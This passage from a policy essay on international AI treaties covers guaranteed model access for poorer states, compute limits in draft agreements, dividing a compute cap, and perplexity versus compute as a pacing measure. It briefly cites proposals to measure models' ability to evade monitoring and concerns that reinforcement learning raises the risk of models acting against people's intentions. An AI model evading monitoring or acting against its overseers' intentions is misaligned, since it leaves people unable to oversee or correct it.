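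The minimum could be fixed or rise with the frontier. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, and the guaranteed model scores 80. If the leaders stop at 100, people who rely on the guarantee will keep 80% of the best available capability. If the leaders continue and the frontier rises by 50% a year, it will reach about 338 after three years, and a fixed 80 will be only 24% of it. A guarantee of a model no more than six months behind would instead provide one that scores about 276, or 82% of the frontier.

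Open-weight models already provide something close to this without a treaty. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months and notes that the best open model cost 60% as much to use as the leading closed model. A delay of three or four months hardly matters for tutoring or crop advice.

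These gaps were measured while Chinese companies were free to train near the frontier and give their models away. A regime that stopped them could widen the gap greatly, so negotiators who want to show that latecomers will have adequate access need a projection rather than the status quo baseline of 93 days. Open releases could also become rarer without a treaty. The World Bank reports that the open share of notable new models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

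A guarantee would also have to survive the kind of order that the US government issued in June. Downloaded weights can survive such an order because no supplier can switch them off. But nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous, so states are unlikely to promise open weights for the most capable models. They could instead guarantee downloadable versions of older models and access to current ones through suppliers in at least two states. A finance ministry that needs the newest model for cyberdefence would still depend on foreign companies, but no single hostile government could cut it off.

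Access is of little use to people without electricity or an internet connection. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and that about 900 million people there are offline. If the guarantee gave the region a quarter of the world's average capacity per person, its share would have to rise to 4.5%, 7.5 times the present level. Much of that capacity could be in other regions if connections were good, but then foreign governments could again interrupt the service. A guarantee that covered only permission to use models would require almost nothing of the leaders, and the 900 million people would still be offline.

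As with income, it matters whether the threshold applies to people or to national averages. Suppose a tenth of the people in one country use AI tools for ten hours a week and the rest never use them, while everyone in another country uses them for one hour a week. Both countries average an hour a week, but if that is the minimum, 90% of people in the first country are below it and nobody in the second is. Applying the threshold to people would also make it harder for a government to meet the guarantee by using the computing power for its own ministries or, worse, for surveillance of its citizens.

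A guaranteed minimum is a better starting point for poor people's development than a right to build that their governments could not afford to use. It would provide most of what Bangladesh asked for at the UN in September 2026 but would not address Pakistan's complaint about who sets the pace. The World Internet Conference proposes hearings on governance decisions, partly modelled on the UN's periodic reviews of each country's human rights record. Hearings would let latecomers object in public, but the states that control the models could still overrule them.

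## Judging a restriction on latecomer states

Before a latecomer state objects to a restriction, it needs to know how large a model it could still train, whether the leading states face the same limit, and what it would get in return. Several draft agreements are specific enough to check on these points.

### Limits in published drafts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 paper by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limits would bind every party, but only the United States and China could approve a run. For a medium-sized run, an American company would need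 the consent of one foreign government, and a Kenyan university would need the consent of two.

Other drafts would allow much larger runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the November 2025 limits with those in three other proposals from the same year: one by Al Ramiah and others, one by Miotti and others, and one by Anthony Aguirre.

| Draft | Approval or licence needed above | Banned above |
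|---|---|---|
| November 2025 agreement | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and others | No figure | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and others | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

The limit in this comparison applies to the size of a training run and is no lower for latecomers than for leaders, but where it is set matters a great deal to a latecomer. The national project with 10,000 chips from the earlier example would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁷ FLOP in nearly eight years. A ban starting at 10²⁴ would stop many models nowhere near today's frontier, such as DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from 2024 that used about 3 × 10²⁴. A ban starting at 10²⁷ would for now restrict mainly the leaders, whose largest runs were approaching that size in January 2026, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade*.

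*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a draft treaty under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The laboratory would give latecomers a stake in frontier development that they could not afford alone if every state could join, but it would be an exclusive AI regime if only a few could.

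The November 2025 draft would let latecomers keep using existing AI. It suggests attracting members by offering them protection and the use of AI infrastructure. It would also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Parties would refuse AI chips to states that stayed out, and might impose sanctions on them. As with Forethought's plan, a projection baseline for judging this offer should be a world with no agreement, not exclusion under the agreement.

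Even a limit that applies to everyone can preserve the leaders' advantage. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the draft, people could keep using those models, but a latecomer could not train an equivalent. This is grandfathering that protects past models instead of past emissions. It matters less for open-weight models, which a latecomer can download, than for the best closed models, which would stay with a few companies in the leading states.

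### Dividing a cap on computing

A treaty could ban large training runs, which would not require states to divide anything, or it could cap total large-scale computing and give each state a share. Suppose states A, B and C use 80, 15 and 5 units of computing a year and have 20%, 30% and 50% of their combined population. They agree to cap their total at 50 units a year, and a frontier training run needs 30 units.

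| Rule | A | B | C | Who can do a frontier run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By past use | 40 | 7.5 | 2.5 | A |
| By population | 10 | 15 | 25 | Nobody alone |
| Halfway between the two | 25 | 11.25 | 13.75 | Nobody alone |

If the states divide the cap by past use, A can train a frontier model, while B and C have only 10 units between them. If they divide it by population, A and C could pool 35 units, or B and C could pool 40, but A and B would have only 25, which is too few. Any frontier project would therefore need C, which has almost no AI industry. C could sell A the 20 units that A lacks, or ask for access to the model and a say in how A builds it.

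If the states gradually shifted from allocating shares by past use to allocating them by population, A would lose its ability to train alone a third of the way through, when its share dropped below 30 units. A government that had accepted a slow transition might be surprised by how suddenly it lost the ability it cared about.

None of these rules allows more than one frontier run a year, because two would need 60 units. The cap therefore provides most of the safety, and how it is divided mainly determines who controls the run and who profits from it.

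Emissions allowances, by contrast, are useful in almost any amount. A country can run one small power station with 2.5 units of emissions and two with 5 units. With 2.5 units of computing, C could train a small model, or adapt and run models that others had trained, but one-twelfth of a frontier run would not give it one-twelfth of a frontier model's value. C could therefore use its allowance under a cap on all computing, but not under a cap that covered only frontier runs.

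Trading may not help C, though it is the usual remedy for an allowance of the wrong size. If the states divide the cap by past use, A already has enough for one run. Even if A bought everything that B and C owned, it would have 50 units, 10 short of a second run, so C's 2.5 units would be worth nothing to A for frontier training. C could save its units, but it would need 12 years to accumulate the 30 needed for a run, and frontier models would have advanced by then.

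*AI Cap-and-Trade* shows how latecomers fare when regulators hand out allowances according to present use. The proposal is meant to save energy and help smaller companies compete. It caps the computing that companies use to run models for customers. It exempts all training, including frontier training, because its authors, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, think a general cap would harm advanced research.

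Regulators would give allowances to companies free of charge, using this formula:

**Allowance = current computing × benchmark energy use per calculation × assistance factor**

The assistance factor is normally 1, but regulators could raise it for companies they wanted to help. A company with no current computing would still get nothing, because the factor would be multiplied by zero. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances because a company like OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to turn many of them away. That concern is reasonable for companies, but a treaty that used the same formula for states would give the largest allowances to those that already had the most computing. The formula also rewards companies for using more computing, much as Kigali's later reference years reward states for higher use.

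Bornstein and Bedi make allowances free partly because companies might otherwise move to countries without the scheme. That argument is weaker for a global treaty, since companies would have fewer places to go. Their own mathematics also suggests that states could divide allowances much more equally without wasting computing. In their model, a company chooses how much computing to use by weighing the benefits against its running costs and the market price of an allowance:

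**x\* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))**

Here *x\** is the amount of computing the company uses, *a* is the running cost per unit, *b* is the allowance price and *k* describes how quickly the benefits of more computing diminish. The size of the company's free allowance does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect how much computing the company does. It only determines whether the company buys or sells allowances. If *k* is 1, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.03, each company uses 5 units, compared with 10 if allowances did not exist. A company given 8 free allowances would sell 3, and one given 2 would buy 3.

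Regulators could give poorer states large allowances to sell without changing how much computing companies use. This result depends on the economic model's assumption that each extra unit of computing is worth slightly less than the one before. The assumption fails for a frontier training run, where the thirtieth unit may be worth more than the previous 29 together. Tradable allowances are therefore better suited to sharing the computing that runs AI models than to sharing the right to train the most capable ones.

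### Three restrictions and three baselines

Most latecomers will probably face either a universal ban, which stops everyone at the same level, or a two-tier limit, which lets the leaders go further than the rest. The leaders could combine a two-tier limit with guaranteed access to their models. Most latecomers will not be offered a share of a cap that they could use to build a frontier model.

Suppose a latecomer's welfare is 100 today. Without a restriction, it would reach 112 unless a catastrophe reduced it to 0. Under a universal ban that everyone obeyed, it would certainly reach 106. Under a two-tier limit, the leaders would merge their work into one project with a fifth of the original risk of catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurred, the latecomer's welfare would reach 108, or 111 with guaranteed access.

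| Restriction | Status quo baseline | Projection baseline | Entitlement baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal ban | Gain of 6, because people keep existing models and still benefit from ordinary growth | Gain only if the chance of catastrophe without the ban is above about 5.4%, because progress is slower | Meets the claim to equal treatment, but falls short if people cannot use existing models |
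| Two-tier limit | Gain of 8 without a catastrophe, because some of the leaders' progress spreads | Gain only if the chance is above about 4.4%, because access is worse than without a limit | Fails, because the leaders keep what they forbid to others and owe nothing in return |
| Two-tier limit with guaranteed access | Gain of 11 without a catastrophe, because access improves with the frontier | Gain if the chance is above about 1.1%, because the latecomer gives up very little | Meets the claim to access, but falls short without a share of the gains and a say in the limits |

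Each percentage is the chance of catastrophe, *p*, at which the latecomer would do equally well with and without the restriction. For the universal ban, 112 × (1 − *p*) equals 106 at that point. A two-tier limit leaves a fifth of the risk in place, so 106 is replaced by 108 × (1 − *p*/5), or by 111 × (1 − *p*/5) with guaranteed access.

All three restrictions look like gains against the status quo baseline, so it is little help in choosing between them. Against the projection baseline, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% should, on these numbers, reject the universal ban and the plain two-tier limit but accept the two-tier limit with guaranteed access. A generous guarantee therefore reduces how much a latecomer has to trust the leaders' estimate of the danger, which gives leaders who sincerely believe in the danger a practical reason to offer one.

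A projection also depends on whether others comply. If one company secretly broke the universal ban and created a 3% risk of catastrophe, the latecomer's expected welfare would fall from 106 to 102.8. The ban would then benefit the latecomer only if the chance of catastrophe without it was above about 8.2%. A latecomer could reasonably support a universal ban in principle but reject one with weak inspections.

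The entitlement verdicts rest on the assumption that latecomers have a claim to access and equal standing, but no right to build dangerous models. A state that claimed such a right would say that all three restrictions wrong it. If latecomers have only the more modest claim, the plain two-tier limit is the hardest to defend, because it guarantees neither access nor equal standing. It also does badly on Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit if the leaders could easily provide the guarantee. The choice between a universal ban and a two-tier limit with guaranteed access is closer. It depends on how likely the leaders are to keep their promises and how much safer a single project would be.

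### Choosing what to measure

Most of the drafts use training compute to decide which models are dangerous. The main practical advantage is that inspectors can count chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three every year.

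At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. To keep the same cap on capability, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which are widely used AI chips, could do that much training in about 27 days. They cost roughly $500,000, according to the November 2025 agreement. The limit, which initially affected a few giant data centres, would by then also affect universities and small companies in many latecomer states.

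Barnett also asked whether limiting compute would slow these improvements. He listed 36 innovations that went into the open model families Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers had used. About half of the innovations would still have been possible with only eight H100s, or with only the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model. He counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts, but researchers under a limit would also have used their compute more carefully. A compute limit therefore seems unlikely to stay effective without frequent changes or, as the November 2025 draft proposes, restrictions on research. Those restrictions would also bind scientists in latecomer states, who might want better methods because they have few chips.

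Smaller runs are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could find most facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. A facility with the equivalent of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and looks like ordinary commercial equipment from outside. As the limit falls, inspectors have to check more places in more countries. Poor states with no frontier developer may still need officials who can register chips, escort inspectors and investigate smuggling. A fair treaty would count that work as part of their burden and pay for it.

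Compute has also become a less complete measure of model training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute. Developers now rely more on later stages of training and on distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs, and regulators often leave some of this computing out of their totals. A latecomer could use distillation to get a capable model from a modest training run, so a compute limit might restrict it less than negotiators intended.

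In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This measure would capture better methods as well as more chips. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

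*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A perplexity limit would also adjust by itself when methods improved, whereas negotiators would have to keep lowering a compute limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls perplexity an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or behaving well.

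A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

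Kaplan also objects that developers could make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. He adds that a limit might push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share the concern about gaming, pointing out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so might stay within the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, but worse than other ways to slow development.

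Kaplan has the stronger case against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki never proposed that and acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* would also track how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate their computing power.

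Both sides propose limits for developers, not a division of anything between states, so a latecomer state without a developer would have no obvious part in setting those limits. The choice of test text could matter to such a state later. OpenAI's published figures measure how well models predict the company's own code, so they are of little use for judging a model that a Bangladeshi university has trained mainly on Bengali.

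A good measure of danger is usually a poor measure of what latecomers receive. A treaty could limit capability while measuring guaranteed access by the number of people who can use a model, how often they can use it and how many months it trails the frontier. The climate treaties likewise count emissions in tonnes and finance in dollars. If an AI treaty measured only compute, the leaders could meet their obligations by shipping chips to a ministry, even if nobody outside it ever used them.

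### Errors to check for

An AI treaty could repeat Kyoto's mistake of fixing its lists of states. The November 2025 draft would make the United States and China the first members of its Executive Council. Other states could join, but the council would make its main decisions by consensus, so either founder could presumably keep a new AI power out. A published test for membership would be fairer. For example, any state whose developers use more than 5% of the world's large-scale computing could get a seat.

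Numerical limits can go out of date too. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to review them every year or even every couple of months. Frequent reviews make sense for safety, but a latecomer government might spend years paying for a data centre and then find that it can no longer use the centre for the training it had planned. The treaty could require the parties to compensate poorer states for lawful investments that a later change made useless.

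States can easily inflate their projections, and the effects can be much worse when a frontier run requires a minimum number of units. Suppose the three states divide their 50 units according to projected use instead. A expects to use 100 units, B 30 and C 20, so A gets 33.3 and can do a frontier run. If C then announces a national AI programme and raises its projection to 50, A's share falls to 27.8 and it can no longer do a frontier run alone. C gains only 7.2 units, still can't do a frontier run, and may never have intended to build anything. The leading states can also overstate the danger of letting others build or the benefits they plan to share.

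An honest projection can also be badly wrong. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, developers would have taken about four and a half years to reach a limit 0.1 below their current level, but at the new rate they would take less than eight months. A latecomer that agreed to wait until the leaders reached some milestone could have misjudged the wait by several years.

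A third error is to assume that whatever a state receives reaches its people. Suppose C has 50 million people and gets 25 units because of its large population. It sells 20 of them to A for $1 billion each. Shared equally, the $20 billion would give each person $400, but the government could keep it all. A better test is to count the people below the guaranteed minimum of access before and after the treaty, including those their government would rather leave out.

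The last check is whether the restriction specifies who pays, which the $100 billion climate promise did not. If the latecomer in the table sees only an even chance that the leaders will honour their guarantee, it gains from the two-tier limit only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 2.8%, instead of 1.1%. A credible guarantee would state an amount, a date and a share for each leader. The November 2025 draft already requires Executive Council members to fund the coalition's regular budget through assessed contributions, and a treaty could fund access the same way.

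The treaty would also need a penalty for leaders that don't pay. Releasing latecomers from the limit, on the model of Article 4.7 of the climate Convention, would be a poor remedy because it could put everyone at risk, including the latecomers. The treaty could instead reduce the leaders' allowances. If leader A started with 40 units and lost 30% of them until it paid, it would have 28 and would have to pay before beginning its next frontier run.
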